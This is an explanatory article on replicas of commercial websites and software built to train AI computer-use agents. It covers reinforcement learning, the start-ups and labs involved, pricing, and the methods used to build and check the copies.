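# Replicas of commercial websites and software for training computer-use agents

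## What a training replica is and why agents do not simply practise on the real site

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its interface by reading the screen, clicking, typing and scrolling. Developers want these agents to do everyday jobs such as booking travel and scheduling meetings, and the agents need somewhere to practise. A training replica is a working copy of a particular commercial website or program, run for this purpose by someone other than the original's owner. *REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, 2025) provides copies of 11 well-known consumer sites. One of them, FlyUnified, imitates United Airlines' booking site. An agent can search for flights there, pick a seat and make a simulated booking.

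A replica copies a live site that anyone with a browser can already open. People build replicas mostly because of how agents learn.

### What the agent sees and does

An agent works in a loop. The software around the model sends it an observation, the model replies with an action, and the browser carries out the action, which changes the page. In *WebHarbor* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 153 website replicas, the model receives at each turn the current screenshot, the page's address, information about the window and its tabs, a text note on what the last action did, and the written history of its reasoning and actions, but no earlier screenshots. It then chooses among 13 browser actions, including clicking a point, dragging, typing into a field, scrolling, going back, switching tabs and declaring the task done.

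Other designs rely less on pictures. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) lets agents read the page's HTML or its accessibility tree, a compact outline that lists each link, button and field with its role and text. It also numbers the elements, so an agent can select a button by its number instead of its coordinates.

On a copied airline site, a task might be to book the cheapest morning flight from San Francisco to Chicago on 12 December, with an aisle seat. The agent fills in the two airports, picks the date, sorts the results, opens a fare, chooses a seat, enters the passenger's details and confirms. One complete attempt is called a rollout, and its recorded steps are called a trajectory.

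Training on the copied site requires seed data, the records that fill it before an attempt begins, such as flights, fares, free seats and a customer account. The site's state is everything it has stored at a given moment, so making a booking changes the state but scrolling down the page does not. Training also requires a reset, which returns the site to the same starting state before the next attempt, and a verifier, a program or model that determines whether the attempt succeeded. In this example, the verifier might check that the database holds one new booking, on the right flight and in an aisle seat. The replica, seed data, tasks, reset and verifier together make up an environment.

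*CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu et al., 2026) defines each training item as a triple (t, s, r), where t is the instruction, s is a reproducible starting state, and r is a reward function that maps the final state to a score between 0 and 1. The three must be consistent. If the instruction requires a morning flight on 12 December but the seed data contains none, the task is impossible, and a verifier that checks for one will fail every attempt.

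Garg and colleagues describe the interaction as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard formal model for an agent that acts on incomplete information. At step t the site is in state s_t, the agent receives an observation o_t and chooses an action a_t, and the next state is T(s_t, a_t). T is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. The observation o_t shows only part of s_t; for example, the agent may see ten flights on its screen while the database holds hundreds.

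### Imitation, and trial and error

AI companies began with imitation. According to The Star's *Silicon Valley builds Amazon and Gmail copycats to train AI agents* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, they recorded hired workers ordering lunch on DoorDash or typing numbers into Excel, and trained models on the mouse and keyboard data. This method, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), makes the model more likely to take the recorded action at each step. It needs only the recordings, so no website has to be running. But a model that reaches a page the worker never opened has no example to follow.

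In reinforcement learning (RL) the model makes the attempts itself, and training shifts it towards those that earned more reward. The method in *CUA-GYM* shows why this calls for so much repetition. The model makes a group of attempts at one task from one starting state. Each attempt i earns a reward r_i, and its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose eight attempts at the flight booking produce two successes (reward 1) and six failures (reward 0). Then μ is 0.25 and σ about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the actions in the successful trajectories more likely and the others less likely. The comparison is fair only if all eight attempts faced the same flights, fares and free seats. Otherwise the model may get credit for an aisle seat that happened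 to be open on the third try.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the agent learns nothing from the group. Flight booking is a long-standing example of this problem. Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) noted in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* that one mistake can ruin the whole sequence of actions. The flight-booking environment in *Learning to Navigate the Web* (2019) allowed more than 14 million different instructions and had about 100 elements on the page in each episode. Under plain trial and error, most episodes produced no learning signal.

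The common remedy is to start with imitation and continue with trial and error. Liu and colleagues warned that a model that starts with imitation tends to overfit, but developers still use this approach. Before RL, Wang and colleagues collected 3,578 successful trajectories from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, for the learner to imitate. Developers can also use replicas for imitation alone. In Microsoft's *Echoverse* (2026), a set of synthetic applications for training agents, GPT-5.4 attempts each task, a verifier keeps the successful attempts, and a much smaller model learns from them by SFT.

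### What goes wrong on the live site

The most immediate obstacle is that websites block automated traffic. Div Garg, whose company built FlyUnified, told the New York Times that a developer wants thousands of agents running at once. The Star's reprint also quotes him as saying: "If you do that on a real website, you will get blocked." *WebHarbor* reports that in its experiments, bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks (roughly 114) in Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live sites.

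The 38% figure deserves some caution because it comes from one team, which was presenting replicas as the alternative. Blocking also depends on where the traffic comes from. Microsoft tested one trained model on live sites with and without BrowserBase, a hosted browser service that avoids many of the blocks aimed at data centres. With it, the model's score rose from 37.2% to 43.4% on Online-Mind2Web, and from 55.6% to 71.5% on WebVoyager, another live-site benchmark. A developer can therefore recover part of the loss by paying for such a service. But both teams were only evaluating agents. Training repeats the same task thousands of times, and The Star reports that sites such as Amazon and Airbnb are especially likely to bar that repetition.

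If the airline let the agents in, every successful rollout would buy a real ticket. The group of eight above would charge somebody's card twice and take two seats off sale, and a training run contains thousands of such groups. Garg and colleagues list payments and other changes of state among the reasons live sites are unsafe and costly even for testing. With email or chat, a clumsy attempt sends a message to a real person.

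The developer also cannot undo what the agent does on a real site. If the agent buys a ticket, cancelling it leaves a cancellation in the account's history, and fares have changed in the meantime. The site changes even when the agent does nothing, as owners redesign pages, listings change and dates pass. Microsoft points out that an occasional evaluation can tolerate these changes but training cannot, because the thousandth attempt has to be comparable to the first. Whoever runs a replica can also create situations on purpose. Garg and colleagues mention out-of-stock items, slow connections and server errors, which an outsider cannot trigger on a commercial site.

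Grading is harder too, because the live site's true state is in the owner's database. Only United, for example, can look up whether a booking exists and what it contains. An outside developer sees only the screen, and must trust a confirmation page or ask another model to judge the screenshots. Wang and colleagues argue that such judges add noise to the reward, and that this destabilises training. They consider real websites unsuitable for RL because outsiders cannot set, inspect or restore their state.

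Much of the work people want to delegate also requires a login. Microsoft's examples are email, banking, health records and the internal consoles that companies use to run their computing. Agents cannot practise there without real accounts, and public benchmarks that use live sites mostly avoid tasks that need a login. *WebHarbor* reports that all 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks are labelled as requiring no login, and that only one of WebVoyager's 643 tasks explicitly asks the agent to sign in with credentials. In WebHarbor's own replicas, 1,117 of 3,518 tasks depend on a login.

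Training on live sites is still possible. A group including several of the WebHarbor researchers trained OpenWebRL, WebHarbor's main comparison, by RL on 2,102 tasks across 704 live websites. The difficulties depend on the task. An agent that looks up a baggage allowance needs no account and changes nothing on the site, so its main problems are blocking and changing pages. An agent that buys the ticket faces all of these problems. The people who argue against live training in print are mostly people who build replicas, which is a reason to be careful with their percentages. It does much less to weaken the argument about resets, since an outsider cannot roll back an airline's database.

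### From cached pages to copies of named sites

Well before language models could use a browser, researchers wanted a web that did not change. For *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) had crowdworkers write questions and demonstrate the answers on real websites, and saved the traffic between browser and server to build an offline approximation of each site. Zhou and colleagues later objected that agents in such environments can reach only the states that the collectors had saved. An agent cannot open the page for a particular flight, for example, if no crowdworker opened it during recording. MiniWoB, a suite from the same period, avoided this problem by replacing real sites with small made-up pages that have buttons to click, forms to fill and options to select.

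Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built something closer to a working shop. They scraped 1.18 million products from Amazon and put them in a store they designed, with four types of page, where an agent could type a search or choose a button. The environment computed the reward automatically from the type, attributes, options and price of the product the agent bought. They trained agents on it by both imitation and RL, and the best one completed 29% of the purchases, compared with 59% for practised human shoppers.

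WebArena followed in 2023. Zhou and colleagues wanted realistic sites without CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that screen out bots) or unpredictable changes in content, so they installed open-source software of the kind that runs many real sites and imported data from the real counterparts. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) lists Postmill for a Reddit-like forum, Magento for the shop, GitLab for code, MediaWiki for an encyclopedia and OpenStreetMap for maps. At release, the best GPT-4 agent completed 14% of the 812 tasks, while people completed 78%. In 2026, Wang and colleagues listed Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 65.6%.

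Copies of named commercial sites came next. Garg and colleagues posted *REAL* in April 2025, whose 11 sites include copies of Amazon, Airbnb, Gmail and Uber. In 2026 coding agents greatly reduced the human effort needed to build such copies, and the collections grew to 94 mock web applications in *CUA-GYM* and 153 sites in *WebHarbor*.

People call all of these clones, mocks, mirrors or synthetic environments, even though they differ in a way that affects how to read the evidence. FlyUnified copies a single named service, United's website, so anyone can compare the two to judge its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the original in appearance, content and behaviour. It can fall out of date when United redesigns its checkout, and United may have legal claims against whoever made it.

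WebArena's forum runs on Postmill, an open-source program that its developers permit others to run. Postmill does the same job as Reddit but has different menus, so an agent that practises there learns how forums work in general and may still have to learn Reddit's menus. GitLab is the exception in the collection, because Zhou and colleagues built their version from the actual GitLab project.

WebShop's store is an invented site. Its products came from Amazon, but no other store has the same pages, so WebShop has no original layout to match or keep up with.

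Some recent environments fall in between. Microsoft calls each of its larger Echoverse applications a faithful stand-in for a widely used product, but names it after the type of work. EchoForge, for example, is a code-hosting site like GitHub. The mock applications in *CUA-GYM* start from research and reference screenshots of a real product, but Wang and colleagues distinguish them from fixed website replicas because the same mail program can open with an empty inbox for one task and a large backlog for the next.

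## The companies that build replicas and what they have copied

Most commercial replicas come from small start-ups that sell them to AI developers. Neither side publishes much about the deals, so outsiders rely on a few demonstration sites, some funding announcements and interviews with people in the industry.

### The start-ups and their websites

The New York Times report of December 2025, reprinted in The Star, names three of these start-ups. Div Garg's AGI, Inc. built FlyUnified, a copy of United's website, and removed the airline's name and logo after its lawyers complained. It also built Omnizon, a copy of Amazon; Staynb, a copy of Airbnb; and Go Mail, a copy of Gmail. Menlo Ventures and other investors had put $10 million into the company. Robert Farlow's Plato copies websites and other software, and John Qian's Matrices copies websites, but the reporters do not name any of their copies.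 Some start-ups put their replicas on the public internet, where anyone can see them, to advertise to large AI companies.

Several founders worked on agents before they sold replicas. Cerebral Valley's *AGI, Inc* describes Garg's company as a spin-out from the team at MultiOn, an earlier agent start-up. Plato's co-founder Pranav Putta trained computer-use models at MultiOn.

Halluminate, which launched in August 2025, came out of similar work. Its two founders had been writing tests for companies that make browser agents. One of them, posting as wujerry2000, introduced Westworld in *Launch HN* on the forum Hacker News. Westworld is a collection of synthetic consumer and business applications, where agents can plan a holiday on a flight-booking site or clean up outdated records in a sales platform. The flight site needs no internet connection, so customers can run it directly on their own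 training computers.

Forum readers asked why everybody demonstrates agents by having them book flights, which most people do only occasionally. The founder agreed that the example was overused but said AI labs value it because a single task requires the agent to consider personal preferences, compare many options, do arithmetic and operate an awkward interface. The labs hope an agent that learns these skills by booking flights can use them on other tasks.

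According to the same post, one customer's agent became about 20% better at picking dates after training on the flight simulator. The founder gives no starting score or number of attempts, and does not say whether the customer measured the gain in the simulator or on a real booking site. The claim is therefore weak evidence of what an agent can do on Expedia.

Scale AI, long one of the largest suppliers of training data, offers four practice websites, each with a built-in reset and verifier. Its *Website Environments Overview* lists Calendr for appointments, Cloudfile for storing files, Pandora's Inbox for email and Shopora, a "Sephora-style" shop. Only Shopora's description mentions a real company, so the other three are closer to WebArena's forum than to FlyUnified.

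### From shopping sites to office software

More than 35 companies were selling RL environments in January 2026, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an article in the research newsletter SemiAnalysis. The count covers every kind of environment, including coding exercises. Some of these companies hire overseas developers to reproduce the interfaces of sites such as DoorDash and Uber Eats. Others have copied Slack, Salesforce, Gmail, Discord, Microsoft OneDrive and Atlassian's project management tools.

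Copies of business applications are more useful for training when they are combined. In one of Kourabi and Patel's examples, an agent is writing software in a code editor when a message arrives in a copy of Slack asking for a change to the feature. The agent has to notice the message, work out how it affects the unfinished code and continue working, a kind of task that a copy of a food-delivery site doesn't offer.

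Barber and Denain found the same shift when they gathered answers from 18 people at start-ups and AI labs for the research institute Epoch AI, in an article from early 2026. Their interviewees described growing demand for tasks such as filing an expense report or updating customer records. One founder expected this work to "explode" during the year, because labs look for tasks that are both valuable and easy to measure. Founders of such companies have every reason to talk up demand, but investors evidently agreed with them:

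- In March, Fortune (2026) reported that Deeptune had raised $43 million to simulate the daily work of accountants, customer-support staff and the engineers who keep software running. The Decoder's *As demand for realistic AI training grows, Deeptune raises $43 million*, citing Fortune, adds that Deeptune has built hundreds of environments for leading labs.
- In June, Patronus AI (2026) announced $50 million for what it calls Digital World Models. These are AI models that generate simulated software and workflows, so the company would not have to program every environment by hand.
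- In October, Plato raised $16 million, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, reported. It now copies the software and tasks of jobs in customer support, finance, accounting, human resources and healthcare administration.

Fleet, another seller of environments, has reached a valuation of $750 million, according to Palazzolo in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data*. Some investors in these companies work for likely customers. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, invested in Deeptune, and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, invested in Plato. Their investments suggest that people close to the buyers expect the market to grow, but they are much weaker evidence that the copies make agents better.

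### Who buys the copies

The Times says that AI companies pay start-ups such as AGI and Plato for replicas. It names OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic as companies that use RL to build agents, but does not link any of them to a particular purchase. Kourabi and Patel write that OpenAI has bought hundreds of copied websites to develop and train ChatGPT Agent, its product for carrying out tasks online. This is the most direct claim about a named buyer of website replicas, though they cite no contract.

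They also describe how the labs differ as customers. Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and is often a new company's first customer. They think it wants many competing suppliers to push prices down. OpenAI buys from fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall. At Google DeepMind, research teams make their own purchases. Google already owns Docs, Sheets and Gmail, so it has less need to buy replicas of them.

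Some press accounts misidentify the companies that build the replicas. TechRepublic's *Tech Giants Build Fake Amazon and Gmail to Train AI Agents* (2025) says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are building exact replicas of popular platforms, and credits the Times with the story. The Times had reported that start-ups build the replicas for companies like these.

TechRepublic's account is still partly true, though for reasons TechRepublic does not give. Amazon says in *The unseen work of building reliable AI agents* that its AGI Lab is building its own practice environments. Microsoft also built its own, the Echoverse applications. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs had recently brought substantially more of this work in-house. A lab that builds for itself avoids paying a supplier's profit margin and keeps its training plans private.

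Privacy matters a good deal to these buyers, because a list of the websites and programs that a lab orders reveals much of what it wants its next agent to do. According to Kourabi and Patel, Scale AI took in more than $1.4 billion in 2024, and all the major labs were customers. After Meta absorbed most of the company, several of those labs largely stopped hiring it because they did not want Meta to learn what data they were requesting.

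Sellers often don't know exactly how customers use their replicas. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say how much customers use the environments for RL and how much they use them to produce good examples for SFT. Another thought that labs behind the leaders leaned towards SFT because large-scale RL is difficult to run. So when a seller says that a leading lab "uses" its replica, the lab may have run thousands of attempts at every task or recorded a few hundred successes.

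### What they cost

Almost all the public figures on price come from Kourabi and Patel's article and from Barber and Denain's interviews.

| What the lab buys | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of one website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel, January 2026 |
| A good copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One person whom Barber and Denain interviewed |
| One task with its grader | Mostly $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Several of their interviewees |
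| A contract with a supplier | $300,000 to $500,000 | One researcher at a younger AI lab |
| A contract with a supplier, per quarter | Often $1 million or more | One founder |
| Sole use of an environment | 4 to 5 times the ordinary price | Two founders, independently |

Barber and Denain repeat the $20,000 figure from SemiAnalysis, so the two articles count as one source for it. More people support the range for tasks, but that range covers RL tasks in general, and its $20,000 extreme applies to software engineering tasks.

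The website often seems to cost less than the tasks built on it. Barber and Denain say that one computer-use environment can support hundreds of tasks. At their rates, 200 tasks would cost between $40,000 and $400,000, which is two to twenty times the price of the site. Somebody has to think of each task, check that an agent can complete it with the seed data, and write a grader that the agent cannot fool.

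Website copies also seem to be a small part of a large lab's budget. If OpenAI bought 300 sites at $20,000 each, it spent $6 million. Barber and Denain cite a report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on RL environments of all kinds. They also cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

The cost of computing gives labs a reason to pay for quality. Mechanize, which itself sells environments, estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during RL training. On that estimate, a lab that saves $500 by buying a badly made task may waste several times that amount training on it. One lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that sellers commonly have an AI throw together a buggy website, so the market is full of useless environments. Halluminate's founder argued that a copy that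 is 80% right is not good enough, because even small differences from the original affect performance.

### Sole use or shared use

A replica is software, so its maker can sell the same copy to many labs. Two labs that buy the same airline site train their agents on the same menus and the same mistakes, which affects how alike those agents will be.

The sources disagree about whether exclusive or shared arrangements are more common. Kourabi and Patel say most of the companies they discuss serve labs under exclusive contracts. Halluminate said in 2025 that it shares its simulators of public consumer sites among customers and builds private ones for business software. Its founder thought it wasteful for every lab to build its own copies when one supplier could keep a catalogue for all of them.

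ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, described a busier resale market in November 2026. It estimated that American data companies sell Chinese labs roughly half a billion dollars of data, including RL environments, and identified at least nine of the sellers. Chinese labs reportedly buy exactly the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI because the American labs have already found out which ones work. Suppliers can sell an existing product again at almost no extra cost.

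ChinaTalk uses a copy of PowerPoint as an illustration to explain the trade, but the sale it saw data on was of software-engineering environments, which Mercor, a large data company, sold to Alibaba. Halluminate's plain statement about its own practice is better evidence for shared website replicas.

ChinaTalk also says that American labs may pay up to four or five times more for an exclusive product, which matches Barber and Denain's figure and may repeat it. The multiple helps explain why exclusive contracts were common. Kourabi and Patel found that nearly all the sellers were young companies with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. A company that sells one replica to three labs earns three times the ordinary price, while a single exclusive sale can bring in up to four or five times that price. With six or seven willing buyers, selling to all of them earns more than an exclusive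 sale, so the arrival of Chinese customers gives suppliers a reason to refuse exclusivity or charge more for it.

Exclusivity also protects less than the buyer might hope, because a supplier barred from reselling its copy of PowerPoint can still build a second one for a competitor and avoid the mistakes it made the first time.

How long a copy stays valuable is less clear. Kourabi and Patel describe a website replica as a one-time purchase that a lab reuses for later models. In ChinaTalk's view, the value fades as models improve, until a developer might as well have a strong model such as GPT-6 Astra make the practice material instead. Suppliers who believe this will want to sell quickly to as many labs as they can.

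### AGI's scores on its own copies

AGI, Inc. sells practice sites and also offers AGI-0, an agent that operates browsers, phones and desktop computers. The company has published scores for its agents on the sites it built.

The first came with the launch of the *REAL* benchmark. Garg reported in *Introducing REAL Bench* that the company's unreleased Agent-0 completed 45% of the 112 tasks, while the best outside model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, completed 41.1%, a difference of about four tasks. He also argued that because the sites are replicas, an agent that can do a task on the copy should be able to do it on the original, but he offered no test of this.

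AGI, Inc.'s *What is REAL Bench?* later gave AGI-0 a much higher score of 99.8% for controlling a browser, which means that it failed about two of 1,000 shopping tasks. The company built both the agent and the cloned shop where it ran the tasks, and it reported the result itself. Garg lists RL training among the intended uses of the *REAL* sites, and the company does not say whether AGI-0 had practised on the shop before the test. Even if the score is accurate, it may reveal little about how AGI-0 would do on Amazon, where the pages differ and the owner may block it.

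Outside models have also improved on these sites. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores about 75% on the benchmark of Garg and colleagues, according to a results table from Stanford's AIMS Lab. The table covers 233 tasks instead of the original 112, so the score is not directly comparable with the 41% from early 2025, but that earlier figure is now out of date as a measure of what agents can do there.

AGI, Inc. reports a score of about 76% on OSWorld, a public benchmark of desktop tasks. Its research team describes training an agent by reinforcement learning on OSWorld's virtual machines, with a program that checks each attempt. An agent trained on a benchmark's own machines has an advantage on that benchmark that it will not have on a customer's computer.

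### Copying a whole job

Farlow told the Times that Plato wants to build environments that "capture entire jobs that people do". He argued that if developers can re-create all the software and websites people use, they can train AI to do the jobs, and eventually to do them better than a person.

Rayan Krishnan, whose company Vals AI tests AI models, doubted that agents were close to this. He told the same reporters that agents could do much less than companies wanted, and were so slow that a person might as well do the clicking. He was describing the products of late 2025, and agents have improved since. But scores on replicas do not show whether agents are still too slow. *REAL* marks each task as a success or a failure, so an agent that takes twenty minutes to order a pair of shoes can score as well as one that takes twenty seconds.

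Farlow's argument also assumes that a job consists mostly of operating software. An accountant who has mastered the accounting program must still decide which expenses to question and whom to ask about them.

Plato's plans for its new funding suggest that it partly accepts this. According to the company's press release, which Simplify's *Plato* reprints, Plato will pay professionals to re-create their own jobs, and it is developing longer sequences of work in which the agent deals with simulated people. It will also have agents do real tasks to collect experience that its simulations do not yet contain. Simplify notes that Plato has not disclosed its revenue or named any customers.

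AGI, Inc. has changed its focus. Its website now describes it as an AI lab "bringing intelligence to the edge", which usually means running AI on people's own devices. The description does not mention replicas.

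## How a replica is built

Someone copying an airline's website can study the pages it sends to a browser, but not the programs and records on the airline's servers that produce them. The builder therefore has to reproduce the pages and write new software behind them that responds in much the same way. In most of the projects published in 2026, coding agents (AI systems that write, run and correct programs) do the bulk of this work.

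### From a list of tasks to a working site

The *WebHarbor* team published the instructions it gives its coding agents, so its method is the easiest to follow step by step.

The team starts by choosing tasks, which determine how much of the site it needs to build. A replica for training agents to book flights, for example, can leave out most of what an airline's website has on lost luggage, credit cards and job applications. For each task, the team works out where the agent starts and finishes, which items it must be able to find, what it has to click or type, and what the site should have stored at the end. For 15 sites, the team reused tasks from the WebVoyager benchmark. For the rest, people listed each site's main functions, a language model expanded the lists into possible tasks, and people revised the results.

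A coding agent then opens the live site in a real browser, which it controls with an automation program called Playwright. The instructions forbid downloading a page's source code directly, though that would be quicker. Many modern sites send the browser a nearly empty page and a program that fills it in, so a direct download could miss the list of flights. The agent saves screenshots, the finished structure of each page and the addresses of its images. It also records how search, login, account pages and forms behave, along with the date, language, time zone and window size.

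Next it writes a new application in Python, with templates that imitate the original's layout and typefaces. Every visible filter, tab, sorting control and form has to work, so a "sort by price" button must reorder the flights. The application keeps all the site's records in a SQLite database, which is a single file.

The instructions ask for seed data with roughly 50 to 200 main items, plus four standard customers (Alice, Bob, Carol and David) who already have past orders, saved items and payment methods. If a search for morning flights returned only one flight, the computer-use agent could pick it without reading anything, so for each task the database should hold one to three items that meet every condition and at least five that fail exactly one. On the airline site, a near miss might be a cheaper flight that leaves just after noon, or a morning flight with no aisle seats left. The coding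 agent also removes giveaways, such as a product title that contains the answer or a default sort order that always puts the right item first.

In *Mage-VL-Cowork*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the WebHarbor replicas at Microsoft and filled their databases mostly from public sources, including ESPN, Stack Exchange and OpenStreetMap. Where a record had no description or picture, a model generated one to match. They labelled the generated material separately, and their verifiers check answers only against the original facts.

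Finally, the coding agent attempts every task in the browser and repairs whatever stops it. If a fare leads to a missing page, the agent writes the page. If a finished booking does not show up under the customer's trips, it adds the code that stores the booking. After each repair, it restores the seed data and restarts the task, continuing until it can finish every task through the visible interface. It is not allowed to test the site by sending requests straight to the server, because that would skip the form checks and redirects that a computer-use agent will meet.

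### What the builder has to guess

Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *WebAnything*, write down what an outsider can learn about a site as

E = (E_p, E_r, E_b)

where E_p is the structure and appearance of its pages, E_r is its resources, such as fonts and images, and E_b is its behaviour. The behaviour is a list of triples (o_t, a_t, o_{t+1}): what the browser showed before an action, the action itself, and what the browser showed afterwards.

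Suppose a booking page shows a total of $214, the builder selects an aisle seat, and the total changes to $243. The triple records that this seat added $29, but not why. The airline may charge $29 for every aisle seat, or the price may depend on the route, the number of seats left or the customer's status. The builder can rule out some of these explanations by trying other flights, but the server may use information it never sends to the browser.

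Payments and refunds are even harder to observe, because the builder would have to buy and cancel a real ticket. Xie and colleagues advise against collecting account credentials, personal information or payment content. The builder therefore probably has to guess more about the last steps of a purchase than about the search page, although those steps matter most to an agent that buys things.

Uber calculates fares and finds drivers on its own servers, which are hidden from outsiders. UDriver, the copy of Uber in Garg and colleagues' *REAL* collection, uses adjustable settings instead: a fare multiplier, a discount, a delay for the simulated driver search, and switches that make the search or the booking fail. The price and wait an agent sees are believable, but real drivers and passengers don't affect them. This hardly matters if the task is to order a ride to the airport, but an agent trained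 to wait for a cheaper fare would be learning a pricing rule that the builders made up.

### Copies engineered one by one

Garg and colleagues built their 11 sites with React and Next.js, two widely used toolkits for web interfaces. They fixed all prices, availability and messages. They also locked the clock, so a date picker always opens on the same day. They used some AI-generated data where they needed realistic content.

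Their sites keep their state in localStorage, a small store inside the visitor's browser. This makes the copies easy to run for many agents at once, because each browser holds its own bookings and messages and no shared database is needed to keep them separate. However, agents in separate browsers cannot affect each other through the site. If one agent makes a booking on the Airbnb copy, another agent playing the host will not see it.

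The builders also deliberately left out parts of the originals. Every site opens with the user already logged in, and none has a CAPTCHA or other bot check. This saves time when testing whether an agent can book a flight, but the agent gets no practice signing in.

A finished copy can be reused for new tasks. AGI Inc's *AGI SDK*, the toolkit for running agents on these sites, now includes a second set of tasks for the same 11 copies.

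### Coding agents with screenshots or a plan

*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, March 2026) introduced VeriEnv, which uses a coding agent for most of the engineering. The researchers give GPT-5.2 screenshots of a site, and it writes the application, a database and Python commands that let other programs query the database. It then opens the copy in a browser, looks for faults and fixes them. The researchers produced 149 sites this way.

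The Python commands help create tasks as well as grade them. For the copy of Apartments.com, a model proposed the task of sorting the listings in Columbus, Ohio, by price and naming the cheapest. A short program ran the same search on the database and returned a name and a price, which confirmed that the task had an answer.

A screenshot of a filter panel does not show what the site does when no apartment matches the filters, or whether it saves them for the visitor's next visit. The coding agent has to fill such gaps from its general knowledge of how websites work. Chae and colleagues accept that the copies differ from the originals and aim to preserve the functions that agents need for training.

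Wang and colleagues used three agents to build CUA-Gym-Hub, a collection of 94 mock applications. They used data on what people do at work and which software they use to choose many of the applications. For each one, a Plan Agent researches the product and writes a specification of its features, data and page layout. A Dev Agent writes the application. A Web Agent then tries every button and field, compares the results with the specification and sends the Dev Agent a list of differences. The Dev and Web agents repeat these steps until they agree.

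This catches a button that does nothing, but not a mistake in the plan. If the Plan Agent overlooked Gmail's Undo Send option, the Dev Agent would not build it and the Web Agent would find nothing missing. Someone would have to compare the replica with Gmail itself to notice the gap.

### People who check the copies

That comparison is the main job of *WebHarbor*'s human reviewers. A contributor picks a site and directs a coding agent as it builds the replica. A reviewer then compares the replica with the live site, carries out each task from start to finish, and records any problems. The agent fixes them, and the reviewer retries the affected tasks before approving the site.

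In the project, 57 people from 26 institutions finished 153 sites in about five months. A site typically went through two or three rounds of review, each lasting one to two hours. Review therefore took two to six hours a site, or very roughly 300 to 900 hours for the whole collection. All contributors and reviewers were volunteers who received credit as authors.

The team introduced these checks because its coding agents could complete a task and still overlook pictures that did not match their descriptions or buttons that did not respond. In a pilot, the agents missed such faults on about half of the 26 sites. A person notices these faults quickly, but the reviewers mostly follow the listed tasks, so they are less likely to find a fault on a page that no task visits.

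### A separate program that checks the copies

*WebAnything* (October 2026) aims to build replicas without human help once someone has set up the system and authorised access to the sites. One agent explores the live site and builds the copy. The system then freezes the copy, and a separate verifier opens it and compares it with evidence from the original. This verifier judges the website, whereas the verifiers in earlier sections judge an agent's attempt at a task. It cannot edit the code, so it can't repair a fault itself and then approve the result.

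When the copy does not behave as expected, the system checks the saved evidence to find out why. If the evidence shows the correct behaviour, the builder made a mistake and receives a repair order listing the action, the expected result and the actual result. If the evidence is inconclusive, the system inspects that part of the live site again.

In the copy of Figma, a design program, the box for writing a comment opened in the wrong place on the drawing and looked wrong. The saved evidence already showed the right position, so the builder changed the page without revisiting Figma, and the verifier confirmed the correction. The copy of Ctrip, a travel site, had five faults, including a broken destination search. Three of them, affecting favourites, draft bookings and resets, came from a setting that stopped the copy from writing to its own storage.

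The copy of another site, Stashmedia, shows why a builder should not check its own work. The builder checked 25 pages and reported no broken images or requests to outside servers. The verifier examined the same files and found both problems on three archive pages. A replica that fetches images from the original site is not self-contained and loses those images when it is offline.

Xie and colleagues have stronger evidence that repairing the copy solves problems than that returning to the source does. They traced 18 problems from the verifier's report through a change to a later successful check, and every change was to the code or to the way the copy ran. Their records show that the system returned to two live sites for more evidence, but not that this resolved the original questions.

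The project's total of 244 counts sites for which the group has a copy with a recorded homepage, though the homepages for United Airlines and one other company were blank. Of the 85 sites with construction records, 59 passed, 6 failed, 15 were blocked by obstacles at the live site, and 5 had no report. Xie and colleagues do not calculate a success rate from these figures because the standard for passing changed during the project.

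### Recording a site instead of rebuilding it

A recording avoids much of the guesswork because it contains the real server's responses. In *Weblica*, a project at Apple, Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) had an agent carry out tasks on live sites while they recorded all the traffic between the browser and the servers. During training, the site's own code runs in the browser, and their system, Weblica-Cache, responds to its requests from the recording. The text, pictures and layout come from the original site, and menus that need no new data open normally.

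This revives the approach of *World of Bits* with a good deal more automation. The main technical problem is recognising a request that the system has seen before. Suppose the recording contains a search with these details:

- from: San Francisco
- to: Chicago
- date: 12 December
- session: 8f3a
- time: 09:14:07

When an agent repeats a recorded search during training, the session code and the time are different, so an exact lookup fails. Kar and colleagues play the session back, collect the requests that go unanswered and match each one to the most similar request in the recording. The system compares the two to find the details that change from visit to visit, then writes a rule for that site to ignore those details. With the rule in place, the two searches match and the agent gets its list of flights.

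If the agent clicks on 13 December, the browser sends a request with a new date, and the recording has no response for it. The system cannot generate one because it stores only the airline's responses, not the flight and fare data used to produce them. A looser rule that also ignored the date would be worse, because the agent would see the flights for the 12th under the heading for the 13th. A rebuilt site can search a database, so it can respond for any date its seed data covers.

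Bookings cause a similar problem. After reserving seat 14C, the agent may open its list of trips to check that the reservation is there. A recording can show the list only as it looked during the original session. Kar and colleagues cite tasks that change a site's stored data as an example of what is hard to get from recordings.

For those, a second method called Weblica-Synth has Claude Code generate websites from a chosen skill, a type of business and a visual style. The about 2,800 websites it has produced are not replicas of particular services. They have no server, so the browser stores the shopping basket, as in *REAL*.

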